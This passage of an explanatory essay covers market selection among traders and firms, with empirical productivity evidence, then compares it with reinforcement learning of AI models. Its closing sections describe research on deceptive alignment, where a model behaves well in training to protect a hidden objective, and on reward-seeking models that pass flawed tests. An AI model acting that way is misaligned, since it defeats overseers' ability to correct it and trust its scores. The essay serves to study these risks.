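The 1992 result leaves open what happens if nobody follows the logarithmic rule. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni 2000) notes that the traders who prosper most in that case are not necessarily the best forecasters. Sandroni studied traders who choose both their saving and their investments to maximise utility over an unlimited life. If some of them have correct beliefs and all are equally patient, only traders with accurate beliefs survive. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley 2006) extends this result to any economy with complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible outcome, provided that total output stays within fixed limits.

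Attitudes to risk do not affect who survives in these models. To see why, suppose that each trader buys claims to consumption in every possible future. He buys more of each claim until the satisfaction from one more unit, weighted by how likely he thinks that future is, is in proportion to its price. Both traders face the same prices, so for two equally patient traders

u₂′(c₂)/u₁′(c₁) = k × p₁/p₂

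where u′(c) is the satisfaction from one more unit at consumption c, p is the probability that a trader gave in advance to everything that has happened so far, and k is a constant that depends on their initial wealth. In the coin market, p₁/p₂ is multiplied by 1.2 after every head and by 0.8 after every tail, so it grows without limit in the long run. Limited output then has the same effect as it had on the owners of firms: u₁′ cannot fall to zero, so u₂′ must rise without limit, and the second trader's consumption falls towards zero.

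Risk attitudes affect only the speed of selection. With logarithmic utility, u′(c) is 1/c, and the first trader typically consumes 99 times as much as the second after 228 rounds. If both are more cautious and u′(c) is 1/c², they make smaller bets, and the ratio is only about 10 to 1. The argument assumes that u′ rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, which excludes traders like the woman who bet everything on heads.

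Patience can still compensate for bad beliefs, as it did for bad management in Blume and Easley's model of firms. They define a trader's survival index as ln β − I, where β is his discount factor and I is the relative entropy of his beliefs, a measure of how far they are from the truth. If the true probability of each outcome is p and he believes it is b, I is the sum of p × ln(p/b) over all outcomes. It is zero for the trader who knows the odds and about 0.020 for the one who thinks the coin is fair. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market disappears. If the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.95 and the mistaken one 0.98, the mistaken trader gains 0.031 a round from patience and loses 0.020 from his error. He therefore takes over the market, and the price settles at the wrong value of 0.5.

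These results concern traders who maximise expected utility. Scott Condie examined traders who dislike unknown odds so much that they judge each investment by the least favourable of several possible probabilities. Blume and Easley report his finding that such traders can survive competition with utility maximisers with accurate beliefs when total output carries no risk, but do not affect prices in the long run. When total output is risky, they disappear if the true probability lies well inside the range they consider.

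### How accurate a belief has to be

Selection can take a very long time to remove small errors. A trader who believed the probability of heads was 0.59 would take about 22,000 rounds, on average, to fall behind by 99 to 1, which is almost ninety years at one round per trading day. His error is a tenth as large as that of the trader who thinks the coin is fair, but reducing him to the same share takes almost a hundred times as long.

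Traders can also learn the odds. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) compared Bayesians with traders who use "no-regret" algorithms from computer science. A trader's regret is the logarithm of the wealth he would have had under the best fixed division of his money, chosen with hindsight, minus the logarithm of his actual wealth. Easley and colleagues proved that a trader survives only if his regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some constant.

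This standard is demanding. Good no-regret algorithms keep regret growing only as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so average regret per round falls to zero, yet their users vanish in competition with a Bayesian who starts with a finite list of possible probabilities that includes the right one. But if the Bayesian's list omits the right probability, even if it includes one very close to it, he settles on the nearest one and eventually loses to any no-regret trader. He also loses if he makes small random errors in updating, even if they average out to zero.

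Easley and colleagues suggest that a trader start as a Bayesian, track how a no-regret algorithm would have done, and switch permanently to the algorithm if his own results fall too far behind. This resembles satisficing, with the algorithm's results as the target. It limits how badly the trader can do when his list is wrong, and still keeps his regret bounded by a constant when the list is right.

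How accurate a forecaster is also depends on the measure used. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an example with three outcomes whose true probabilities are 10, 10 and 80 per cent. Market prices imply 80, 10 and 10 per cent, and a forecaster says 64, 32 and 4. By the common squared-error measure, the forecaster is closer to the truth than the market, yet he loses money on average if he bets in proportion to his beliefs. The survival index explains the loss, since his relative entropy is about 2.1 and the market's about 1.5. His is higher because he gave the most likely outcome only a 4 per cent chance. Gu and colleagues show that a different betting rule, matched to the squared-error measure, would turn his advantage on that measure into an expected profit if the market were liquid enough.

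*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) reports a small betting market among copies of Claude Opus 4.8, a language model made by Anthropic. Three agents bet into a common pool for 40 rounds. One always saw a correct signal, while the others saw signals that were wrong 10 and 25 per cent of the time. The agent with the correct signal ended with at least 99.9 per cent of the money in all five runs. This was an easy test for selection, since the winner's information was perfect. In a separate market, two agents received identical signals and should have finished equally rich, but they did so in only two of the four runs that could be scored. The agents tended to stake everything on one outcome, so a single stray bet could permanently ruin one of them.

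### Markets in which mistaken traders win

When markets are incomplete, an accurate trader may have no way to bet against a mistaken one. Blume and Easley illustrate this with two equally patient traders who can invest only in a single asset. The asset always returns 2 per unit invested, as the realist believes, but the optimist believes it will return 3. Given their preferences, the realist saves a quarter of his wealth each period and the optimist three eighths. Both earn the same return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the realist's rises by half each period. The realist's share of their combined wealth falls from 50 per cent to less than 3 per cent in nine periods.

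The realist invests sensibly, but he saves less because he knows that saving pays less than the optimist thinks. If the two could also trade a claim that paid only when the return was 3, the realist could sell it to the optimist and keep the money. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, and the optimist would have to ignore a disappointing return every period. The example shows that the theorem needs complete markets, but gives little indication of how often incomplete markets favour optimists.

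Economic growth can also help mistaken traders. Expecting to be richer later weakens people's motive to save, but more for some than for others. In Blume and Easley's calculation, growth raises the survival index of a trader whose utility is proportional to c^δ by δ times the economy's growth rate. Suppose the trader who knows the coin's odds has logarithmic utility (treated as δ = 0) and the mistaken trader has a δ of 0.5. If output grows by 5 per cent a round, the mistaken trader gains 0.024, which outweighs the 0.020 he loses through his error. The shape of utility now affects who survives, but it does so through willingness to wait, since the same would happen in an economy without risk.

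### Noise traders

Economists call people who trade on irrelevant information or mistaken beliefs noise traders. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models noise traders who misjudge how variable returns are. Those who underestimate the risk of an asset hold more of it and can earn higher expected returns than rational investors, as long as their trades do not affect prices. De Long and colleagues concluded that such traders can come to dominate the market, even though they take excessive risks and consume more.

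Blume and Easley object that a high expected return does not ensure survival. Suppose each trader bets on a separate coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, and a correct bet always pays double. An overconfident trader believes the probability is 0.9 and bets accordingly.

| Trader | Growth of average wealth per round | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the odds, bets 60 to 40 | 4% | 2% |
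| Overconfident, bets 90 to 10 | 16% | −25% |

The average for overconfident traders is high because a few of them win nearly every toss and become very rich. De Long and colleagues relied on these winners when they argued that risks specific to each trader make individual noise traders less likely to survive, but not noise traders as a group. Blume and Easley reply that the argument holds only with infinitely many traders. In any finite group, eventually no trader is lucky enough to keep the average high. After 300 rounds, the chance that even one of a thousand overconfident traders is richer than at the start is well under 1 per cent. With a million traders, the chance would take only about twice as long to fall that low.

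They also criticise the assumption of fixed prices. If noise traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their errors, and rational traders could profit from the mispricing. This objection is strong when rational traders can bet freely against the noise traders, but weaker in Blume and Easley's own example, where markets are incomplete.

An overconfident trader's survival depends on how he bets as well as on what he believes. Gu and colleagues consider a forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.6 and the market price is 0.5. He is less accurate than the market, but if he buys one contract at a time, he makes an average profit of 0.1 on each. He would ruin himself only if he bet his whole wealth on his forecast. Selection acts on bets, so wrong beliefs can survive if the traders who hold them bet cautiously.

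Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, is more optimistic about noise traders' survival, concluding that they can coexist with disciplined traders because each type does better when it is rare. In the model, disciplined traders profit from noise traders' errors, while noise traders benefit from the liquidity that disciplined traders provide. In one numerical example, disciplined traders settle at 37.5 per cent of the market. But Zhang assumes these benefits instead of deriving them from prices and trades, so the model does not establish that noise traders gain enough from disciplined traders for the two to coexist.

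### Inherited preferences

Wealth preserves a rule within one investor's lifetime. Parents may also pass on preferences to their children, and selection then favours the preferences that lead to the most descendants. Heller and Robson (2020), in *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving*, argue that these preferences need not resemble a cautious investor's.

Heller and Robson consider risks whose outcome passes from parent to child, as when a child copies a parent's method of finding food. Suppose that one method in ten lets people have children at a rate of 5 per cent a year, that people using the other methods have no children, and that nobody dies. If every child draws a method at random, the population grows by 0.5 per cent a year. If children instead start with their parents' method and people draw a new one at random at a rate of 1 per cent a year, Heller and Robson's formula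 gives growth of 4.1 per cent a year. At a redraw rate of 10 per cent a year, growth falls to 0.9 per cent.

The successful families multiply for as long as the good method lasts, so a small chance of a large, lasting gain is worth much more than its average value. Heller and Robson conclude that evolution would make people averse to most risks, because extra food adds less and less to fertility. But it would also make them fond of gambles with a small chance of a very large prize, which Heller and Robson suggest is one reason people buy lottery tickets. In contrast, a trader with logarithmic utility would refuse any ticket that cost as much as its average payout.

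A person's preferences can also affect how others behave. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed studying this by assuming that people choose according to their preferences and that material success determines which preferences spread. In the example of the two firms that each produce 30 units and earn 900, a taste for sales raises firm A's profit only if B's owner knows about it. Suppose A's owner cares so much about sales that he will produce 45 units whatever happens. If B's owner knows this, his most profitable response is to cut output to 22.5, and A earns 1,012.5. If he does not know, he stays at 30 and A earns only 675.

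Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya analysed both cases in 2007. When people cannot observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be one where nobody could gain materially by acting differently, such as the two firms producing 30 each. If preferences are observable, a stable outcome must give people the highest material payoff they could achieve together. Otherwise, newcomers who recognised one another could cooperate among themselves, behave like everyone else towards outsiders, and spread. In the example, two such owners would produce 22.5 each and earn 1,012.5 instead of 900.

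Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed in the same year that in almost every game, a player benefits from some distortion of his preferences away from his true payoff, because it changes how his opponents play. They found that selection may fail to produce payoff maximisers even when people observe each other's preferences imperfectly. These results depend on opponents responding to the particular person they face. In the investment models of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley, traders respond only to prices, so an investor gains nothing from being known to have unusual tastes.

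## What data on real firms show about selection

Selection can make maximisers common only if firms differ in lasting ways, the better ones outgrow or outlive the rest, and their methods persist or spread. Few records show whether a firm maximises profit, so economists mostly study productivity, how much a firm produces from given inputs. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour. Total factor productivity also counts equipment and materials as inputs, so a factory does not rank as more productive just because it owns more machines. A firm that could make the same goods with fewer inputs is usually passing up profit, but even a productive firm may fail to maximise profit because it charges the wrong price.

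### How far apart firms are

Plants in the same narrowly defined industry differ widely in productivity. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that in the average US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th. In China and India the average ratio is above five.

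These gaps have not closed since. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024) compares plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles of productivity in 86 manufacturing industries from 1987 to 2021. In the average industry, the ratio of their total factor productivity rose from about 1.59 to 1.70, or from about 1.58 to 1.63 when larger plants are given more weight. The ratio for output per hour was about 2.6 in 2021.

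Part of the gap comes from inputs that the usual figures miss. When Fox and Smeets (2011), in *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?*, allowed for workers' schooling, experience and pay in eight Danish industries, the ratio of productivity at the 90th percentile to that at the 10th fell from 3.27 to 2.68. Most studies also measure output by revenue, so a plant that charges high prices can look efficient. However, Syverson notes that plants differ even more in physical output per unit of input than in revenue per unit of input. Efficient plants tend to charge less, so revenue figures hide some of their advantage.

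A plant that is more productive than its rivals this year typically keeps 60 to 80 per cent of its lead next year. At that rate, 8 to 33 per cent of the lead would remain after five years. Winter objected that selection works only if behaviour lasts, and a lead that fades this fast gives a firm little time to grow. However, the figures probably understate how long methods last. Even if a firm keeps the same methods, a temporary fall in orders can make its productivity look unstable, and it loses its lead when rivals improve.

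### Who survives and who grows

Syverson says that productive plants are more likely to survive than unproductive ones in almost every country, period and industry that economists have studied. But *Productivity Dispersion and Plant Selection in the Ready-Mix Concrete Industry* (2011) finds that inefficient plants disappear slowly and are not much more likely to close than efficient ones. It attributes this to volatile productivity and to the high cost of opening a plant, which the owner cannot get back by closing it. An owner may sensibly keep a plant open after a bad year if it has a good chance of recovering.

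Selection is stricter where customers have more suppliers to choose from. Concrete is expensive to transport, so a plant competes mainly with its neighbours. Syverson found that in places with more construction, where plants are closer together, average productivity is higher, productivity varies less between plants, and the least productive plants are more productive than the least productive plants elsewhere. This supports Enke's view that survival comes closer to requiring maximisation where firms compete actively.

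Markets select for profit, however, and efficiency is only one source of it. Syverson describes work showing that differences in demand do much to explain which plants survive, even in industries where every plant makes the same product.

The evidence that success leads to growth, as Friedman expected, is more mixed. In *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001), Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan followed US factories that stayed open from 1977 to 1987. Factories with larger gains in total factor productivity tended to increase their output more, with a correlation of 0.24, but these gains had almost no relation to growth in their workforce or equipment.

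*Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* (Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich, 2025) used corporate tax records and found that growth in fixed assets first rises with labour productivity and then falls, so the most productive firms do not expand fastest. Replicator dynamics, in which a better type always grows faster, would not produce this pattern if labour productivity accurately measured how good a firm was. But it is an imperfect measure, because a firm that already owns plenty of equipment will have high output per worker and may have little reason to buy more.

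Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, found something similar among listed US manufacturers. Labour productivity in manufacturing grew by about 3.5 per cent a year from 1987 to 2007 and hardly at all from 2010 to 2022. The most productive tenth of firms in each industry kept improving, but they employed too few people to raise overall productivity much. The firms in that tenth also changed over time, since productivity rankings are less stable than size rankings. If the market had quickly moved business to the most productive firms, they would presumably have been larger. But the paper's main calculation leaves out entry, exit and shifts of business between groups of firms, so it does not measure how much selection contributed.

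### Why a trait that helps firms grow may not spread

Even if a trait makes firms grow, selection may not make it more common. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016), in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*, borrowed a method from biology to explain why. Suppose that two traits, z₁ and z₂, affect growth and that no firm changes either of them. The change in the industry's average of the first trait is then

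Δz₁ = β₁ × Var(z₁) + β₂ × Cov(z₁, z₂)

where β₁ is the effect of the first trait on growth when the second stays the same, and β₂ is the corresponding effect of the second. The covariance measures how far the two traits occur together.

In an example from Holm and colleagues, low wage costs and an easily adapted workforce both help a firm grow. But adapting the workforce means losing experienced people and retraining others, which is expensive, so adaptable firms tend to have high costs. Suppose that both traits have a variance of 1, that β is −0.5 for costs and 0.5 for adaptability, and that their covariance is 0.95. Average costs then fall by only 0.025, compared with 0.5 if the traits were unrelated. A researcher who studied individual firms would correctly conclude that low costs help them grow, yet average costs in the industry would hardly change.

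Average costs can even rise. Holm and colleagues simulated industries of 100 firms with three traits. The first, like high costs, slowed growth, and the other two sped it up. In a typical run with uncorrelated traits, the average of the first trait fell by 0.376. In one run where the first two traits had a correlation of 0.95, it rose by 0.079. The effects of these two traits nearly cancelled out, and the third, which happened to be positively correlated with the first in that run, was enough to raise the first trait's average.

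This matters for the maximisation argument because a firm's practices come in bundles. If every adaptable firm has high costs, selection cannot produce one that is both adaptable and low-cost.

### Dividing up an industry's growth

Economists often measure the importance of selection by dividing an industry's productivity growth into the parts due to improvement within firms, shifts in market share, entry, and exit. Suppose 100 people make desks in three workshops, A, B and C. Ten years later, C has closed and D has opened.

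| Workshop | Workers before | Desks per worker before | Workers after | Desks per worker after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 12 | 50 | 14 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 6 | – | – |
| D | – | – | 20 | 12 |

Average output per worker rises from 10 to 12.4 desks. Workshop A started with 40 per cent of the workers and raised its output per worker by 2 desks, which contributes 0.8. Its share of the industry's workers also rose by 10 percentage points. This adds 0.2 because A was already 2 above the average. It adds another 0.2, the "cross" term, because A improved as it grew, so each of those extra workers makes 2 more desks than A's workers used to. Workshop B shrank but started at the average, so it contributes nothing. C had a fifth of the workers and was 4 below average, so its closure adds 0.8. D has a fifth of the workers and is 2 above the old average, so its opening adds 0.4.

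Other methods divide the same 2.4 differently. One avoids a cross term by averaging each workshop's starting and final shares, and compares each workshop with the industry's average over both dates. Another compares newcomers and closed workshops with the survivors at the same date.

| Method | Improvement within firms | Shifts among survivors | Cross term | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
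| Starting shares | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average shares | 0.9 | 0.3 | – | 0.16 | 1.04 |
| Comparison with survivors | 1.0 | 0.5 | – | −0.1 | 1.0 |

By the last method, D's entry slightly lowered average output, which would have been 12.5 instead of 12.4 if A and B had employed D's workers in proportion to their own size. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit* proposes a method of this kind and applies it to Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000. It finds that other methods misjudged the contribution of entry and exit by up to 10 percentage points of growth, and that shifts among surviving firms were much more important.

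Foster and colleagues applied the first two methods to US manufacturing from 1977 to 1987. The table gives the percentage of productivity growth that each source accounted for in the average industry.

| Measure and method | Within plants | Shifts among survivors | Cross term | Entry and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity, starting shares | 48 | −8 | 34 | 26 |
| Total factor productivity, average shares | 65 | 10 | – | 25 |
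| Output per hour, starting shares | 77 | 8 | −14 | 29 |
| Output per hour, average shares | 70 | 0 | – | 30 |

Economists cite this study for opposite conclusions. Syverson cites it as evidence that shifts towards more productive plants play a substantial role. Fontanelli's *Theories of market selection* (2023) lists it with work by Bottazzi and colleagues (2010) and Dosi and colleagues (2015) as evidence that firms' own learning drives most productivity growth and that selection plays only a residual role. The table fits both descriptions. Improvement within plants was the largest single source of growth in every row, but a quarter or more of the growth came from entry and exit.

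The cross term causes much of the disagreement. In the first row it is a third of growth, and whether this counts as learning or selection is partly a matter of definition. Its size also depends on whether plants' shares are measured by output or hours worked, because factories that became more productive often raised output while cutting staff. Steel plants, for example, became more productive as their workforces shrank. The average steelworker worked at a plant with 7,000 workers in 1980 and at one with 4,000 by 1985.

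Errors in the data can produce the same pattern. If a workshop with 10 workers reports 20 by mistake and then reports the correct number ten years later, its output per worker seems to double while its share of the workforce seems to halve. The method that uses starting shares overstates improvement within firms and makes the cross term too low. Using average shares reduces this problem but counts some of the shift in market share as improvement within firms.

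The measured effect of entry and exit also depends on the length of the period studied. Plants that closed within a year had employed only 2 per cent of US manufacturing workers, while those that closed within ten years had employed 28 per cent. A study of annual changes will therefore find little effect. Newcomers also need time to improve or fail. Entry and exit account for more of productivity growth in recessions, partly because surviving plants improve less. Their share also varies by country. Brandt and colleagues used the same method as Foster and colleagues and attributed 72 per cent of productivity growth in Chinese manufacturing to entry and exit.

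No method of this kind shows what caused a plant to improve. American iron ore mines had produced about two tons per worker-hour for decades when cheap Brazilian ore reached their market around 1980. Syverson recounts that the mines then negotiated looser work rules, which let managers move people between tasks, and by 1985 they produced four tons per worker-hour. The whole gain counts as improvement within firms, although competition prompted it. The mines changed their methods to avoid failing, much as satisficing firms would, so this was not selection.

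Retailing comes closer to what Alchian and Friedman described. Syverson reports that almost all productivity growth in American retailing came from national chains opening stores that replaced less efficient single-store firms. But weak stores did not disappear, and *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* (2025) finds that the productivity gap between stores at the bottom and those in the middle widened between 1987 and 2017.

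### One price for every store

A chain that copies its methods into every new store also copies its mistakes. Suppose a desk company has one workshop in a town where demand is strong and another in a town where customers will pay 20 less for each desk. The company makes the most, 90 a week, by charging 70 in the first town and 60 in the second. If it charges the same price in both towns, whether 70 or 60, it makes only 80.

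Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow looked for losses of this kind in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), using checkout records from food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains. Most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although customers' incomes and local competition varied widely. A store should charge more if its customers are less sensitive to price, so DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated how much each store's sales fell when its prices rose and used the results to calculate its most profitable prices. They estimated that the median chain gave up about $16 million of profit a year by not charging those prices.

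Later work supports the finding and adds detail. García-Lembergman (2025), in *Multi-establishment Firms, Pricing and the Propagation of Local Shocks*, studied the Great Recession, when falling house prices reduced spending in some counties more than in others. Prices in a county responded to falling demand in distant counties served by the same chains, as they would if each chain's head office set one price for all its stores. Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, show that prices are more uniform for some products than for others, even within a food category.

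The lost profit may be smaller than the estimate. Customers might resent paying more than people in the next town, and people in the industry told DellaVigna and Gentzkow that they worried about their brand's image. Uniform prices can also soften competition. A chain that must lower its price everywhere to undercut one local rival has less reason to start a price war, and its rivals may then keep their prices higher too. If either effect is large enough, uniform pricing is the most profitable policy. But people in the industry also often mentioned managerial inertia, which could explain uniform pricing even if it doesn't maximise profit.

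DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that differences in average prices between chains were broadly in line with what would be most profitable. One would expect this if competition or managers' experience had tested each chain's general price level but not its local pricing. When almost every chain prices uniformly, none loses market share to a rival with better pricing, and no chain can see from its accounts what local prices would have earned. Even if chains with half of the industry's capital adopted local pricing and raised their return on capital from 9 to 10 per cent, they would need about 240 years to reach nine tenths through reinvested profits alone.

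### How well management practices last and travel

If firms copied better methods quickly, slow growth and slow exit would matter less. Syverson takes the large, lasting productivity gaps between plants as evidence that imitation is far from perfect. Imitation also seems to work better within a country than across borders. In one study he describes, plants caught up faster with the most productive plant in their own country than with the most productive in the world. Plants that had fallen far behind the world leader stopped catching up with it but still gained on the national leader.

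Growth by takeover can spread good management, but it can also harm a firm's existing plants. Syverson reports Antoinette Schoar's finding that plants became more productive after a diversifying conglomerate bought them, while the conglomerate's existing plants became less productive. Schoar suggested that managers concentrated on the new plants and neglected the old. Because there were more existing plants than new ones, the company's average productivity fell for a time.

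An experiment in Indian textile plants tested how long practices last and how far they spread. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants and compared them with others. *Does Management Matter?* (2013) reported that the new practices raised productivity by 17 per cent in the first year. The owners had not adopted these practices earlier, mostly because they did not know about them or doubted they would help. Competition had not driven the badly managed firms out, partly because better firms could not expand beyond what their owners had time to supervise.

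When the researchers returned about nine years after the experiment began, the plants had dropped roughly half of the adopted practices, though they were still better managed than the comparison plants. At a steady rate, this means losing about 7 per cent of the remaining practices each year. In the earlier calculation of how persistence affects selection, maximisers were left with only 60 per cent of the capital when 5 per cent of them stopped maximising each year. The comparison is loose, because practices that consultants introduce may be less durable than those a firm develops itself, and the practices in these plants may have brought a larger advantage than the one in the calculation.

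Many of the practices had spread to other plants in the same firms, but few had spread to other firms. Plants most often gave up a practice because a manager had left or the directors lacked time, which broadly fits Nelson and Winter's account of routines.

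## Whether training a model is selection with inheritance

Unlike the Indian textile plants, a model doesn't rely on managers to keep what it has learned. Its learning stays in its parameters until further training changes them, so it seems to meet Winter's requirement of persistence easily. Selection might then work within a single model, among its possible behaviours.

### Learning from reward as replicator dynamics

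In 1973 the economist John Cross proposed a simple rule for learning from reward. A learner picks among several actions at random, with some probability for each. When an action brings a reward u between 0 and 1, its probability p rises by

a × u × (1 − p)

where a is the step size, which determines how fast the learner changes. The probabilities of the other actions shrink in proportion.

Suppose that two actions give rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, that the learner is initially equally likely to take either, and that the step size is 0.1. If it takes the better action, that action's probability rises by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03. If it takes the worse one, that action's probability rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02, and the better action's probability falls by the same amount. Since each case is equally likely, the better action's probability rises by 0.005 on average.

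In general, the expected change in an action's probability is a × p × (u − U), where U is the learner's average reward at its current probabilities. This has the form of the replicator dynamic, with an action's probability in place of a firm's share of capital. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that as the steps become very small, the learner's path over any fixed period approaches that of the replicator dynamic. In the example, the better action takes about 110 rounds to go from 50 to 90 per cent.

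Over a longer time, a learner with larger steps can settle on the wrong action by luck. Suppose each action gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is 0.6 for one action and 0.4 for the other. The expected shift is still 0.005, but about 1.5 per cent of learners settle permanently on the worse action, because a run of early rewards made it so common that they hardly tried the other. Halving the step size reduces this to about one learner in 4,000.

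There is only one learner here, and nothing reproduces. Success carries forward because each round starts with the probabilities from the end of the previous round. If the learner reset to even odds before every round, it would be like the firms that toss a coin each period, and after a million rounds it would still take the worse action half the time.

### What gradient training preserves

A neural network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts a task many times, and a grader, often another program, scores each attempt. The training algorithm then estimates the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the expected score, and by how much. The algorithm adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the expected score, and the adjusted network makes the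 next attempts.

Inheritance is strong because each training step changes the parameters only slightly, so the network usually behaves much as it did before. However, different tasks share the same parameters, so training on a second task can damage what the network learned from the first, even though nobody intended to remove it.

The changes made in training are also directed. In the example of the twenty practices, imitators changed one practice at random and found out afterwards whether it had helped, whereas the gradient gives a useful direction for every parameter at once. But like imitation, training depends on partial success. If every attempt at a hard task scores zero, the scores contain no information about how to change the parameters. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this to motives as well as actions, arguing that exploration determines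 which of them are ever scored.

Rare behaviour spreads even more slowly under ordinary gradient training than under Cross's rule. One example is a network with one adjustable score for each of two actions, which it converts into probabilities with the softmax function. If the better action's payoff is d higher than the other's, its probability p rises at a rate proportional to 2dp²(1 − p)² under gradient training, compared with dp(1 − p) under Cross's rule. The table gives the expected rise in p per round, in percentage points, when d is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1.

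| Current probability of the better action | Cross's rule | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.032 |
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.0004 |

A rare action has two disadvantages under gradient training. The network seldom tries it, and a given change in its score has little effect on its probability. A variant called the natural gradient removes the second disadvantage and gives replicator dynamics exactly. *Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, illustrates similar "rich-get-richer" behaviour. What a network tends to do before reinforcement learning can thus strongly affect what it does afterwards.

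Much of that earlier tendency comes from training that involves no selection among attempts. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in existing text. The algorithm compares the model's prediction with the word that follows and adjusts the parameters to make that word more likely, rather than trying out several answers and keeping the successful one.

Reward also differs from profit in that a model can keep running without it, whereas a firm needs profit to pay its bills. Developers choose what to reward, so reinforcement learning is more like dog breeding than market competition. A breeder who selects dogs for their looks may also get dogs with bad hips.

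Traits can spread in this way even if they don't affect the score. Suppose that raising one parameter by 1 would add 0.3 to the expected score and 0.2 to the rate at which a model apologises in conversation. Raising a second parameter by 1 would add 0.1 to the score and reduce the rate of apologies by 0.1. A training step of size 0.1 raises the first parameter by 0.03 and the second by 0.01, so the rate of apologies rises by 0.006 − 0.001 = 0.005. This could happen even if training consisted entirely of mathematics problems. Holm and colleagues found that selection can spread a harmful trait among firms when the firms' traits are correlated. Traits in a network are linked even more closely because they share parameters.

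Useful variety may also disappear. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives replicator-like dynamics for the strategies that language models use when a program checks their answers. A strategy that gives correct answers can still become less likely if it is less general than others or harder to use. Suppose one method solves 80 of 100 problems and another solves 50, including ten that the first cannot. If the model chooses its method without regard to the problem, the second dies out and those ten problems remain unsolved. A model that learned to recognise them could keep both methods and solve 90.

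### Good behaviour without a known goal

The grader scores a model's actions, and several goals can lead to the same actions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Running right and seeking the coin both earn the full reward as long as the coin stays there, just as several of the flour mills' rules were eligible as long as the price did not change.

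Motives that produce the same behaviour in training earn the same reward, so reward alone cannot distinguish between them. (A "motive" here is whatever leads a model to choose actions for their expected results, and need not involve feelings.) Some of these motives may still be more likely to develop than others. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how agents generalise. An agent may therefore learn to pursue whatever is most noticeable in training, even when a less noticeable goal would have earned as much reward.

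In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could produce a network that is itself an optimiser, one that searches through possible plans and ranks them by some objective of its own. This objective might differ from the one the developers trained it on. Natural selection similarly favoured people who left descendants, but people care about many other things and use contraception. Hubinger and colleagues also described "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well during training to protect a different objective from being changed. They showed how such a model could score well, but not how often training would produce one.

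In 2022 Alex Turner objected to the assumption that agents trained with reward will come to want it. He argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot is rewarded for picking up rubbish, it may learn to pick up rubbish when it sees some, without any representation of the reward. *Physics of RL*, a later essay on reinforcement learning, describes the extreme case as a look-up table with a good action for every training task. Such a model resembles Friedman's tree, whose leaves are arranged as if they sought sunlight. The model maximises reward on its training tasks, but this gives no reason to expect it to seek reward elsewhere.

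In their broader behavioural selection model, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris expect that a motive will gain influence if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. The pursuit of reward meets this condition. So do a long-term goal that a model can achieve only if it keeps its influence through training, and a patchwork of habits, each suited to particular tasks. Which of these develops also depends on the model's earlier tendencies and on how easily a network can represent and use each motive.

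The goal that developers intended may do worse than any of these if the grader makes mistakes. Suppose a grader runs ten tests on a piece of software, and one wrongly requires a result that the user did not want. A model that tries to do what the user wants passes nine, while one that tries to pass the tests passes all ten. Training would then tend to favour the second motive, whereas a perfect grader would have rewarded both equally.

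Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take seriously similar motives that carry different risks. Suppose developers test a model by offering it a high reward for a harmful action. A model that seeks reward on its current task would take the offer. One that seeks to keep its influence after training might refuse, because the developers would try to remove any harmful tendency they saw. The two models could behave identically in ordinary training.

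Turner's argument and the behavioural selection model are compatible. Turner denies that reward has to become a goal, and Mallen and Shlegeris count habits among the possible results of training. The disagreement is about which result to expect, which depends largely on whether habits are enough to score well. Habits may be enough if training consists of a few familiar tasks. If new kinds of task keep appearing, a model that works out what the grader rewards can score well on tasks for which it has no habit yet.

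### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

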